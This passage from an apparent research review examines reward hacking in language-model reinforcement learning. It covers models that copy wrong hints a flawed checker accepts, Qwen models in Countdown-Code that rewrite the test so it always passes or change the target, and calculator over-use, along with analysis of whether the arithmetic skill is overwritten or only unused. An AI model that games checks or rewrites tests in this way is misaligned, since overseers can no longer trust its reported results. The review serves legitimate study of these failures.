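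Accuracy is even less informative when the hint is usually right. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on multiplication and division problems with a hint attributed to a Stanford professor. The hint was right 75% of the time, and the model earned a reward only for the right answer. Suppose the model could solve 60% of the problems itself. If it stopped calculating and always followed the hint, its true accuracy would rise to 75%.

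### Checking only the last two digits

The collapse that Moya and colleagues found in a language model is the best replicated of those described here, with five training seeds from each of two starting points. The model receives a rule that turns each 1 or 2 into a pair of digits, and applies it to a string of six digits. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, the string 121122 becomes 122112122121. This task is not strictly arithmetic. Its steps are as mechanical as those of long addition, but nothing carries over from one position to the next.

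A response was correct only if all 12 digits were right, but the checker tested only the last two. Every prompt contained a hint in which the last two digits were right and at least one of the other ten was wrong. Copying the hint therefore always gave a wrong answer, but it earned the reward whenever the format was valid.

Moya and colleagues taught the task to the model, Qwen2-0.5B, through supervised fine-tuning, training it to imitate correct solutions and then adding examples that copied the hint. In the last stage of fine-tuning for their main experiment, 30% of the examples were correct, 30% copied the hint, and 40% had a wrong final digit. They then ran reinforcement learning with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses each.

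In the main experiment, the share of responses to test prompts that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, and the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to an average of 2.2%. The final test used 128 responses per seed, so 2.2% is about three correct responses. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five seeds. With a different mix of fine-tuning examples, acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8% and correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

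Copying won completely even though a correct response earned the same reward as a copied hint. This may be because accepted errors were already more common than correct responses at the start (39.1% against 30.5%), which would favour the errors under Geodesic's result for equally rewarded strategies. The honest strategy also had a lower success rate, because a model applying the rule could get the last pair wrong, a mistake that copying the hint avoided.

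These runs are further from pretrained arithmetic than the copying experiment is. The model had learned the skill only recently, and had learned to copy alongside it. Moya and colleagues also kept the original weights fixed and trained only an adapter, a small set of additional weights. The adapter had to hold both the new skill and the shortcut, which might make the skill easier to overwrite than arithmetic spread through a pretrained network. The test prompts also contained the hint, so the 2.2% measures how often the model applied the rule when it could copy instead.

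The warning about instruction confusion applies more strongly here than in the copying experiment, because the fine-tuning examples had explicitly taught the model to copy. Reinforcement learning then amplified that behaviour. The experiment is good evidence about this amplification, but weaker evidence about how a model abandons a skill when nobody has shown it the alternative.

### Changing the problem

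*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used an arithmetic puzzle in which two models did find a shortcut without demonstrations. The player must combine a set of numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 22 as 3×5+7. The model receives the puzzle in one program file and the test that checks its answer in another, and may edit both. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to an easier one, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The training reward depended on the test and on basic formatting, while a separate calculation checked the answer against the original puzzle.

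Khalifa and colleagues trained eight instruction-tuned models directly in this environment. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit its loophole. The other six got better at the puzzle itself.

Khalifa and colleagues also trained the models to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. Several models that had previously resisted the loophole then learned it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, though Llama 3.1 8B still did not. In its final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed the test with a wrong answer in 96.3% of its greedy responses, so it can have solved the original puzzle in at most 3.7%.

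In a smaller experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the number of solutions the models imitated at 2,000 and varied the share that cheated. All three models they tried began exploiting the shortcut later when 5% of the solutions cheated than when 10 or 20% did. This fits the role of exposure in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

As the models exploited the shortcut more often, the share of puzzles they really solved levelled off or fell. Khalifa and colleagues call this unlearning, but the share would fall in the same way if the models still had the skill and had only stopped using it.

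Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct took different shortcuts, but a single accuracy figure would show only that both failed. The 7B model almost always replaced the test with one that could not fail, which requires no arithmetic. The 3B model left the test alone and changed the target to match an expression whose value it could work out. For the puzzle above, it might write 3+5+7 and change the target to 15. This still required correct addition, but it skipped the harder part of the puzzle, which is searching for a combination that reaches the given target.

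Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exploited the test in 96.3% of responses with greedy decoding, but in 85.0% with sampling. The remaining responses may have included both honest solutions and failures, so the drop does not by itself show that the model could still solve the problems honestly.

### Taking the shortcut away

Of these experiments, Wang and colleagues' comes closest to testing whether the model could still do the task, because they tried removing the leaked answer as well as changing it. Moya and colleagues kept the hint in their test prompts. The format-only run had no hint to remove, but its prompt still asked for the tags that had earned the reward. A prompt that asked only for careful working might have produced more correct answers.

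Khalifa and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model can recover, with runs in which they reduced the reward for exploiting the loophole. The share of puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct really solved recovered and kept rising. But they applied the penalty throughout reinforcement learning, so the model never had to recover from a policy that exploited the test nearly every time. A model that avoids complete collapse could keep a skill that a collapsed model would lose.

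Retraining a collapsed model with a correct checker would test more directly whether the arithmetic skill survived. However, the model might fail to recover even if the skill were intact, because reinforcement learning would have almost nothing to reward at first. At 2.2% correctness, Moya and colleagues' model would produce about one correct response in every three rounds of 16, and the copying model, which copied every time, would produce none. Removing the hint before retraining, or starting with a few worked solutions, would make the old skill more likely to reappear.

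## When the shortcut is a calculator

Like the leaked answers in Wang and colleagues' experiment, a calculator can replace a model's own arithmetic without lowering its score, but here the model is allowed to use the calculator. The model writes a request in a set format, and outside software runs it and inserts the result before the model continues. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model gets the same reward whether it or the calculator did the sum.

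Using a calculator is no problem if the developer only wants right answers. It becomes a shortcut when the training is meant to improve the model's own arithmetic, or when the model will later have to work without the tool.

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, derive when it pays to call a tool. Let p_tool be the probability of a correct answer with the tool and p_own the probability without it. The best policy calls the tool whenever

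p_tool − p_own > (λ / R) · (extra cost of the call)

Here R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is how heavily the reward penalizes calculator use. If only correctness is rewarded, λ is zero, and any gain in accuracy is enough to favor the calculator. A model that gets 98% of its sums right unaided and 99% right with a calculator should then always use it.

The condition determines which policy is best, but not how fast training reaches it. As in the three-strategy model, a model that already adds well would switch to the calculator slowly. Small models have more to gain from a calculator.

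### Rising tool use

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to solve competition maths problems with a Python interpreter, first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem on the AIME, a hard American school competition. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports a smaller rise on Countdown, the number puzzle that Khalifa and colleagues adapted. Calls there rose from fewer than one per rollout to about one as accuracy improved.

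Some of the extra calls probably helped, since accuracy rose too. To find out how many were unnecessary, Zeng and colleagues continued training with a penalty of 0.05 per call on correct answers. On grade-school word problems, the 7B model's calls fell from 2.2 per problem to 0.3, while accuracy stayed at about 92%. On the 2024 AIME, calls fell by half and accuracy slipped from 40.0% to 35.8%, but that test has only 30 problems.

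A model that calls a tool too often may still be able to solve problems without it. Zeng and colleagues report tool-free scores separately for easier and harder word problems. The combined scores are about 86% for the tool-trained 7B model and 92% for the Qwen model it started from. At 32 billion parameters, the tool-trained model and its starting model both score about 95%. The 7B model may therefore have lost some skill, but the evidence is weak because two of the paper's tables differ by about ten points on its accuracy with the tool, and the worked examples could have caused the drop before reinforcement learning began.

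### Taking the calculator away

In 2026 two Stanford students tested the effect of removing the calculator in a course project. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers, using RLOO with eight rollouts per puzzle for 100 steps. A correct solution scored 1, a wrong answer in the right format scored 0.1, and anything else scored 0. When the model wrote an expression between calculator tags, the software paused generation, evaluated the expression and inserted the value. Reinforcement learning did not train the model to produce the inserted values, because the model had not written them.

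Even with two examples in the prompt, the small model used the calculator in only about 1.5% of rollouts. The students therefore gave it a supervised warm start on 4,900 correct solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all of which used the calculator. They then did three reinforcement learning runs, one with no calculator, one with permanent access, and one with access that shrank steadily until it ended two thirds of the way through. They repeated the three runs from a warm start on 865 of the small model's own calculator solutions, and added a reference run with neither warm start.

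Each model gave 16 responses to each of 50 new test puzzles. In the table, pass@1 is the average share of correct responses, and pass@8 is the probability that at least one of eight responses is correct.

| Warm start | Calculator in training | Without calculator: pass@1 | Without calculator: pass@8 | With calculator: pass@1 | With calculator: pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model's solutions | Never | 0.368 | 0.602 | 0.484 | 0.615 |
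| Larger model's solutions | Always | 0.036 | 0.212 | 0.543 | 0.721 |
| Larger model's solutions | Gradually withdrawn | 0.368 | 0.650 | 0.488 | 0.643 |
| Own solutions | Never | 0.551 | 0.723 | 0.576 | 0.701 |
| Own solutions | Always | 0.579 | 0.718 | 0.599 | 0.705 |
| Own solutions | Gradually withdrawn | 0.560 | 0.723 | 0.603 | 0.721 |
| Neither | Never | 0.553 | 0.729 | 0.588 | 0.724 |

After training on the larger model's solutions and with permanent access to the calculator, the model scored 0.036 without the calculator, about a tenth of its score after training with no calculator. The 95% margins on these scores are 0.02 and 0.09, so the choice of test puzzles does not explain the difference. But the margins don't include variation between training runs, and each row comes from a single run.

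The models that started from their own solutions did not collapse. Although they had a calculator, they averaged at most 0.22 calls per response, compared with five or six for the other group. As in Lyu and colleagues' control runs, the shortcut was too rare for training to reinforce much. Permanent access was therefore not enough to cause the collapse without a habit of calling the calculator.

### Did the arithmetic survive?

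The students conclude that the model's behaviour collapsed, rather than its capability. Their best evidence is that about two thirds of its responses still called the missing calculator. In one, the model opened 135 calls and ran out of tokens before giving an answer. A model stuck in such a loop fails however well it can add. Training had rewarded it for calling the calculator and given it no practice at supplying the result itself.

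The students also point to the score of 0.543 with the calculator. That shows the model could still find promising combinations of numbers, but the calculator could evaluate them, so the score is weak evidence of the model's own arithmetic ability.

The looping response is weaker evidence than the students suggest. The puzzle was to make 17 from 49, 41 and 73. The model sent 73 − 49 − 41 to the calculator and then wrote 17, which the students describe as the correct value. The expression equals −17. Had the model stopped there and submitted it, the answer would have been wrong. (A correct solution is 49 + 41 − 73.)

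The stray calls don't easily explain the whole drop either. About a third of the responses contained no call. If the model had solved those at the 0.368 rate of the model trained without a calculator, its overall score would have been at least 0.12. But even if every correct response was call-free, only about 11% of the call-free responses were correct.

Those responses may have come mostly from harder puzzles. The change of prompt may also have mattered. The prompt described the calculator only when it was available, so the permanent-access model had not practised with the plain version during reinforcement learning. But the model may also have become worse at arithmetic. It could still solve some puzzles, with a pass@8 of 0.212.

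The students did not block the calls or retrain the model without the calculator, so it is unclear whether the model lost the skill or just stopped using it. They could have blocked the calls by giving zero probability to the text that opens one, which would have forced the model to write something else.

In *AdaTIR*, Fang and Sun (2026) used a gentler test on maths models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. When a model tried to call a disabled tool, it received a message that the code had not run and that it should continue reasoning. The Stanford model received no reply, and such a message might have broken its loop. Even with the message, a model they had trained to avoid needless calls scored 4.8 points higher on the 2024 AIME than an ordinary tool-trained one, so waiting for a reply is probably not the only thing that hurts tool-trained models.

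### What gradual withdrawal achieved

Gradually withdrawing the calculator prevented the collapse. The model scored 0.368 without the calculator and made no stray calls to it. The students argue that the calculator helped the model find successful solutions early on, and that the model then learned to do the arithmetic itself. They note that its average reward kept rising after the calculator was removed, from 0.420 to 0.485.

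That rise shows the model was improving without a calculator, but ordinary reinforcement learning could have produced it without help from the earlier calculator calls. The model that never had a calculator in reinforcement learning reached the same pass@1. The model whose calculator was gradually withdrawn scored higher on pass@8, 0.650 to 0.602, but with only 50 puzzles the margins of error overlap heavily.

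The students also say that gradual withdrawal kept most of the benefit of having a calculator at test time. But the model trained that way scored 0.488 with the calculator, and the one trained without it scored 0.484. Gradual withdrawal avoided the harm of permanent access, but it seems to have little advantage over leaving the calculator out of reinforcement learning.

### The gap that remained

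Without a calculator, both models scored about 0.18 below the reference run. The students attribute this gap to catastrophic forgetting during the warm start. They think six passes through the larger model's solutions, which were written in an unfamiliar style, overwrote some of the small model's Countdown skill.

Training on the model's own solutions, the other warm start, left no such gap, which fits this explanation. But it used less than a fifth as many examples, so the difference could come from the amount of training as well as the style. The reward was still rising at the last step, so more reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap.

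More basically, the students' write-up is inconsistent about which model the warm start began from. It names both the base Qwen model and a checkpoint that already had supervised training on Countdown, like the one the reference run used. If it was the base model, there was no earlier Countdown training to forget, and the reference run simply had a better start. Testing the model immediately before and after the warm start would show whether it forgot anything.

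### When tool training leaves the skill intact

Vision models offer a useful comparison, because researchers have tested them with and without their tools throughout training. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer questions about images. The models could crop and enlarge part of an image, and only correct answers earned a reward. Ma and colleagues split the improvement into two parts:

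change in accuracy with the tool = change in accuracy without it + change in the gap between the two

Over all of training, the tool-free part accounted for 70% of the total movement in one model and 78% in the other. The two models' final tool-free accuracies were also about the same when they were trained with the tool (0.636 and 0.681) as when they were trained without it (0.644 and 0.678).

Rewarding correct answers can even make a model nearly stop using a tool. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about the three-dimensional layout of a scene. The share of rollouts that used a zoom tool fell from about 20% to 2%, while accuracy rose from 54.5% to 59.2%. A bonus for correct answers that used the tool raised tool use to 100%, but accuracy reached only 59.9%.

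Zeng and colleagues' condition helps explain the contrast with Countdown. Zooming in added little for the vision models, so the reward did little to reinforce it, but a calculator removes a common source of error for a small model. A calculator also does the whole calculation, whereas a model that zooms in must still interpret the image and so keeps practising much of the skill. The vision models were also more than ten times as large as the Stanford model, which may have made their skills less easily lost.

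Early tool use may still have helped. Kim and colleagues banned the tool throughout another run, and accuracy ended at 58.1%, slightly below the 59.2% of the model that had stopped using it. The difference was larger when they encouraged more varied responses. Accuracy then peaked at 62.9% with the tool available and 57.8% with it banned, although the model with access was using the tool in only 3% of rollouts by the end.

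How much of a tool's work a model can take over depends on what the tool provides. *Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools that process information the model already has from tools that supply information it lacks. A tool that enlarges a photograph may supply new information by revealing details missing from the version the model received. A calculator only processes numbers already in the prompt, so a model should be able to learn to do that work itself.

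Cui and colleagues compared models trained with and without visual tools, using four runs of each. Among questions that the starting model could answer only with a tool, they measured the share that the tool-trained model later solved unaided while the model trained without tools still failed. This share peaked at 0.19 and then fell to 0.14 where the model already had the information, but stayed near 0.02 where it didn't. The measure leaves out questions on which the model trained without tools did better, so it shows that some ability transferred but not that tool training was better overall.

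Cui and colleagues then withdrew the tools gradually. Whenever a tool was unavailable, the model had to write a prediction of its output, and training compared that prediction with the real output. This raised the share to 0.42, compared with 0.27 when the tools disappeared all at once and 0.13 when they stayed available with a penalty for each call. When they kept the gradual schedule but removed the training signals based on the real outputs, the share was only 0.16, little better than with ordinary tool training. Most of the benefit seems to have come from teaching the model what the tool would have returned. The Stanford students withdrew their calculator without this teaching, which may be why their model did no better than one trained without a calculator.

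Like the Stanford model, Cui and colleagues' model kept writing tool calls when the tools were no longer available. But it had learned to fill in the results itself, and turning off the tools and removing the instructions about them lowered its average accuracy by less than 1.6% in relative terms.

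## What happens to the arithmetic inside the network

There are two possible explanations for why a model stops getting its sums right. Training may overwrite the weights that do the calculating, so that the skill is lost and the model gets sums wrong even when it works through them. Or training may leave those weights mostly unchanged and alter only what the model selects, such as a number to copy instead of a calculation to carry out, so that the model still has the skill but doesn't use it. A single run could also involve some of each.

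The effect on arithmetic depends largely on how far copying and calculating use the same weights. If they used entirely separate weights, training could reinforce copying without changing the arithmetic.

### How a language model adds

Most language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list layer by layer. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token.

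Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, traced how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add two numbers between 0 and 99. The models represent a number a by its size and by its position on several circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The circle with T = 10 tracks the last digit, so 7 and 27 sit at the same point on it. Together, the size and the circles form a kind of helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined GPT-J most closely. In that model, a small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moves the helices of both numbers to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that into an answer. To check that the model uses the helix, they gave it one sum and replaced some of its activations with a helix fitted to a number from a different sum.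 This pushed the model towards the second sum's answer nearly as strongly as transplanting the full activations from that sum did.

Researchers disagree about whether pretrained models add by a real algorithm. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) notes that several studies found only rules of thumb, each covering a certain range of inputs, with no systematic carrying from right to left. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identifies neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that track features such as the ones and tens digits of the answer. If many overlapping rules produce the sums, overwriting some of them would probably cause errors only in certain ranges. Damage to a shared step, such as combining the helices, would affect nearly all sums.

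A model can also write a wrong digit while its activations still contain the right one. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Shape of Addition* by training probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the units add up to 11 and the tens to 14, so the quantity passed to the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. If noise pushed the estimate above 2, the model would write 751 instead of 651. Errors cluster where the quantity is close to a whole number.

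Training could therefore worsen arithmetic by making such estimates noisier, without erasing any step. That would fit the word-problem run in which the trained model still worked step by step but seemed to make more mistakes, although nobody examined its activations.

*Assign and Add* (2026) describes a small transformer in which attention picks out the numbers to add and a later stage, including an MLP, adds them. GPT-J divides the work in a similar way. In such a network, learning a shortcut could change what attention picks out without changing the stage that does the addition.

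### Small models already copy

Small models have a strong copying mechanism before any reward encourages it. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) had three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters solve grade-school word problems, then edited their working and let them write the final answer. When Liu added a wrong number presented as the answer to the end of the working, the Qwen and Llama models copied it 87% to 95% of the time. The Gemma model copied it much less often.

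Copying also hid arithmetic that the models could do. When Liu gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct correct working that ended in a wrong number, its accuracy was 7.6%. Cutting off the working before that number raised accuracy to 39.9%, compared with 10.6% from the question alone. About three quarters of the recovered problems needed only one more operation on the last number shown. Removing the wrong number raised accuracy by about 10 points for the Llama model and 5 for Gemma.

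In the Llama model, copying seems to depend on a few attention heads. Disabling five of them cut accuracy from 99% to 79%, while disabling five random heads made no difference. Of the 21 wrong answers, 14 were two or three times the correct answer, which Liu takes as a sign that the model was calculating again. In the Qwen model, the mechanism was spread over many more heads. Both models copied before instruction tuning, so the mechanism comes from pretraining.

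The arithmetic experiment used an even smaller Qwen2.5 model, so training may only have had to redirect an existing mechanism towards the number in the prompt. That would help explain why copying took over in five steps. Some redirection was still necessary, because the untrained model's measured copying rate was 0.

A model that does the arithmetic honestly also has to copy, since after writing 29 + 2 = 31 it must copy the 31 to the answer line. Training that reinforces copying therefore probably affects some of the weights that honest calculation depends on.

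### How learning a shortcut can damage arithmetic

A calculation that the model never samples earns no reward, but it also contributes nothing to the weight updates. Disuse alone therefore doesn't damage the arithmetic, except in training set-ups that shrink all the weights slightly at every step. Otherwise, the damage has to come from updates for other behavior that change weights the arithmetic also uses.

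Let A be a score for arithmetic, such as the average log probability of the correct next step once the model has started to calculate. Let g be the gradient of A, which lists how much A rises per unit increase in each weight. If training on the shortcut moves the weights in direction u with step size η, then

change in A ≈ η · (g · u)

The dot product g · u multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds up the results. In a network with two weights, suppose that arithmetic depends only on the first, so that g = (2, 0). With η = 0.01, three possible shortcut updates would have these effects:

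| Shortcut update u | g · u | Change in A |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 3) | −2 | −0.02 |
| (1, 3) | +2 | +0.02 |

All three updates change the second weight equally, but only the one that lowers the first weight harms the arithmetic. Lowering the log probability of each correct step by 0.02 makes that step about 2% less likely. A sum of eight numbers takes seven steps, so the chance of getting them all right would fall by about 13%.

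The formula holds only for small updates, because g changes as the weights change. Over many updates, the damage may build up or reverse. In a large network, two unrelated directions usually have a dot product close to zero, so serious interference requires the tasks to have something in common. Copying and calculating do, since both involve reading digits from the prompt and writing a number on the answer line.

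In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) saw one number skill interfere with another. They trained small transformers from scratch to compare two four-digit numbers. The models learned to compare thousands digits, got worse at it while learning to write "=" for equal numbers, and then recovered. This was supervised training, so the result illustrates interference but gives little evidence of how strong it is in reinforcement learning.

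### Failed calculations among successful copies

Calculations that the model samples can change the weights even if they get no reward. Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains seven successful copies and one failed calculation. The average reward is 7/8, so each copy has an advantage of +1/8 and the failed calculation has −7/8. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into about +0.38 and −2.65. The negative advantage applies to every token in the failed calculation, including those in correct steps, and can make the calculation less probable. If the eighth rollout had been a correct calculation, all the rewards would have been equal and every advantage zero, so the calculation would not have become more probable.

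On average, this should discourage the model from starting calculations, but not teach it to prefer wrong steps. Suppose it has written "25 − 12 =" and usually continues with 13 but sometimes with 14. Rollouts with 14 nearly always fail, whereas those with 13 fail only if a later step goes wrong. The model therefore gets a heavier penalty each time it writes 14. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, 13 becomes more likely and 14 less likely over many groups of rollouts. If updates were exact and changed each probability separately, the model would calculate less often but no less accurately.

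In practice, each update uses only a few rollouts, so a correct step can become less likely because the one calculation that contained it went wrong later. Updates also change weights that different steps share, so making the model less likely to start a calculation can disrupt the steps that follow.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured this kind of spillover in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. For each maths question, they started from the same weights, made a single GRPO update on eight rollouts, and measured how the log probability of the correct rollouts changed. Many became barely more likely, and some became less likely. When they removed the penalties on wrong rollouts, the gains were much larger, often several times as large.

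The smallest gains occurred on questions where the wrong rollouts were nearly right or had the right answer in the wrong format. The paper's mathematical analysis helps explain why. A penalised token's effect on a token in a correct rollout depends on the dot product of the activations at those two points, weighted by how similar the model's prediction errors are there. This is essentially the interference formula for the network's final layer. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use tools and finds that spillover also grows when the wrong responses were already improbable.

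Late in a shortcut's takeover, a failed calculation meets both conditions, because it resembles a correct one and has become rare. Correct calculations also get little positive advantage to offset the spillover. But both papers studied training that rewarded correct answers, and nobody has measured the spillover while a shortcut is taking over. Penalties also aren't always harmful. Some correct rollouts gained more with them, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained without them scored 1.3% lower on average.

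The pressure also stops once every rollout in a group copies. The copying run reached that point in about five steps, which left little time for damage to build up.

### How far the weights move

Weight changes in the model used for the copying run were measured only after training with an honest reward, which improved its arithmetic. Each weight matrix changed by about 0.03% on average, with little difference between layers. Activations changed more in deeper layers, by about 25% in the last one. Random weight changes of the same size changed the deep activations roughly a hundredth as much. A small weight change can therefore have a large effect if it is in the right direction, so a change of 0.03% in a shortcut run would not rule out damage to arithmetic.

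In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and similar methods to count how many weights had changed. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. The lowest figure, 68.5%, was for a DeepSeek maths model trained with GRPO. The changed weights were spread across nearly all the matrices.

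Some of those weights may have changed by too little to show up. The models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, so a weight that changed by 0.03% would look unchanged. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that over 99.4% of the weights look unchanged in this format after each step of GRPO, even though small changes accumulate in the 32-bit copy kept during training. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that rounding only exaggerates an existing pattern, in which reinforcement learning tends not to change the weights that contribute most to a matrix's main directions. This would help pretrained skills survive if they depend mainly on those weights.

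In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined how weights change when training rewards a shortcut. They repeated Wang and colleagues' experiment with leaked answers on the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the model was tested without the leaked answers, its accuracy peaked at 0.505, but was 0.190 after one pass through the data and 0 after two. They also compared the main direction of the weight changes at steps 20 and 80. Without a shortcut, the average similarity between the two directions was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. With the shortcut, the average was about 0.2 lower, and the similarity in some layers was below 0.1.

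They then restricted the updates to directions learned from a short period of clean supervised training. With this restriction, accuracy after two passes was between 0.51 and 0.53. This links the collapse to the direction of the updates, but it doesn't settle whether the unrestricted model lost its skill, because the restriction also delayed the shortcut. A model that has barely taken up the shortcut would keep its accuracy whether or not the shortcut destroys the skill.

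The internal signals for arithmetic seem to change little after training with a reward that doesn't favor a shortcut. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo-3 on addition. Probes recovered the carries about equally well before and after reinforcement learning. The written working improved more clearly, since all the versions answered more accurately when Dalton gave them the final version's working.

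The activations that reveal a carry may not be the ones the model uses to add. When Dalton tried to switch a carry on or off by altering these activations, the best method produced the expected answer in only 8 of 64 cases (12.5%). A copying model might be unable to add even if its activations still revealed the carries.

### Skills that later training hides

Experiments with other skills show that a model's accuracy can fall sharply while most of the skill stays in place. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small transformers to count letters in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more b than a, so a model could get the answer by counting the a's and adding one. The fine-tuned models stopped giving correct counts of a when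 asked, but deleting just 5 to 15 neurons brought much of that ability back. Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for a small change like this that fine-tuning adds on top of an intact skill.

The shortcut that Jain and colleagues studied still required the model to count the a's, so training kept that skill in use. A model that copies a displayed answer needs no arithmetic, so its training does not exercise the skill. The size of the updates also matters, since they found the original count harder to read from the activations when the learning rate was larger.

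Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found the same kind of hidden knowledge in a model that had learned facts about 100,000 invented people. They trained it to answer questions about these people, and then about 20,000 new ones. Within 150 steps of training on the new people, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They retrained the model briefly on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, or to 96% if they retrained only after finishing the training on the new people. The retraining did not include the tested answers, so the model must have kept them. Zheng and colleagues call such a fall in accuracy spurious forgetting.

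Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how new training can hide old facts without erasing them. In their simplified network, each fact has a key k, which represents its subject, and an activation h, from which the network reads the answer. While the network learns n new facts, the activation of an old fact i changes at the rate

−(1/n) Σ_j (k_j · k_i) δ_j

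The sum runs over the new facts, and δ_j is the gradient of the error on new fact j. As in the interference formula, a dot product determines how strongly learning one thing disturbs another. The part the keys share shifts all the old facts in the same direction, so the network favours the new answers, but the old facts remain distinct from one another. The part specific to each key disturbs each old fact differently, and this slower damage accumulates.

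Palit and colleagues tested this in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. They fine-tuned it on new facts until it could no longer recall many old ones, then removed the strongest direction from each matrix's weight change. This restored its recall of most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. In some runs, the old facts also returned without this edit as the model kept learning new facts that it had to memorise one by one. The old facts did not return when the subjects of the new facts hinted at their answers.

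Training on a copying shortcut reinforces one behaviour on every prompt, so its updates should also have a large shared part. By analogy, most of the early collapse would be a change in which behaviour the model selects. Because copying works for every sum, further training on the shortcut would not bring the arithmetic back. The analogy is untested, because these experiments used supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, and on facts, whereas addition is a procedure.

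Related evidence comes from a case in which reinforcement learning raised accuracy. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training that rewarded incorrect answers. The model had improved on a benchmark whose answers it had probably memorised in pretraining. Resetting the MLPs in layers 18 to 20 to their original weights cut accuracy from 98% to 86% on problems that the training seemed to have taught the model to answer from memory, but barely changed accuracy on other problems. Reinforcement learning had apparently strengthened a mechanism for retrieving memorised answers and left ordinary problem solving much as it was.

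### What would favour each account

Several experiments on a collapsed model could help separate the two accounts. Each assumes that researchers still have the original model for comparison.

| Experiment | Result that favours overwriting | Result that favours a change in selection |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the first correct steps of a sum and measure the probability of the next one | Lower than in the original model | About the same as in the original model |
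| Remove the strongest direction from each matrix's weight change | Copying stops, but the sums are still wrong | The model calculates correctly again |
| Restore the original weights only in the layers that add, and supply the first steps | The remaining steps improve | Little changes, because those layers were still working |

If the model relearned the skill much faster than it learned a new one of similar difficulty, that would also support a change in selection. Supplying the first steps is the easiest of these experiments, but the prompt must not contain a number the model can copy, because Liu's experiments show that such a number can hide a step the model can do.

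What happens to the arithmetic may also change during a run. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, recall collapsed early because of the shared shift, and the lasting damage built up later. The copying run collapsed so quickly that the model's arithmetic may still have been largely intact. In the run with leaked answers, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9, so some rollouts were still failing and their penalties could keep changing the weights. This gave lasting damage more time to build up.

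## How to tell a lost skill from an unused one

When a model scores zero on sums after training, a different prompt, sampling method or extraction rule might still recover correct answers. It makes sense to start with tests that change only the prompt and leave retraining until last, because retraining changes the model itself.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A dispute over GPT-4 shows how a change in behaviour can look like a lost skill. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The average response shrank from 821 characters to about 4, because the June version gave no steps even though it was asked to show them. The older GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

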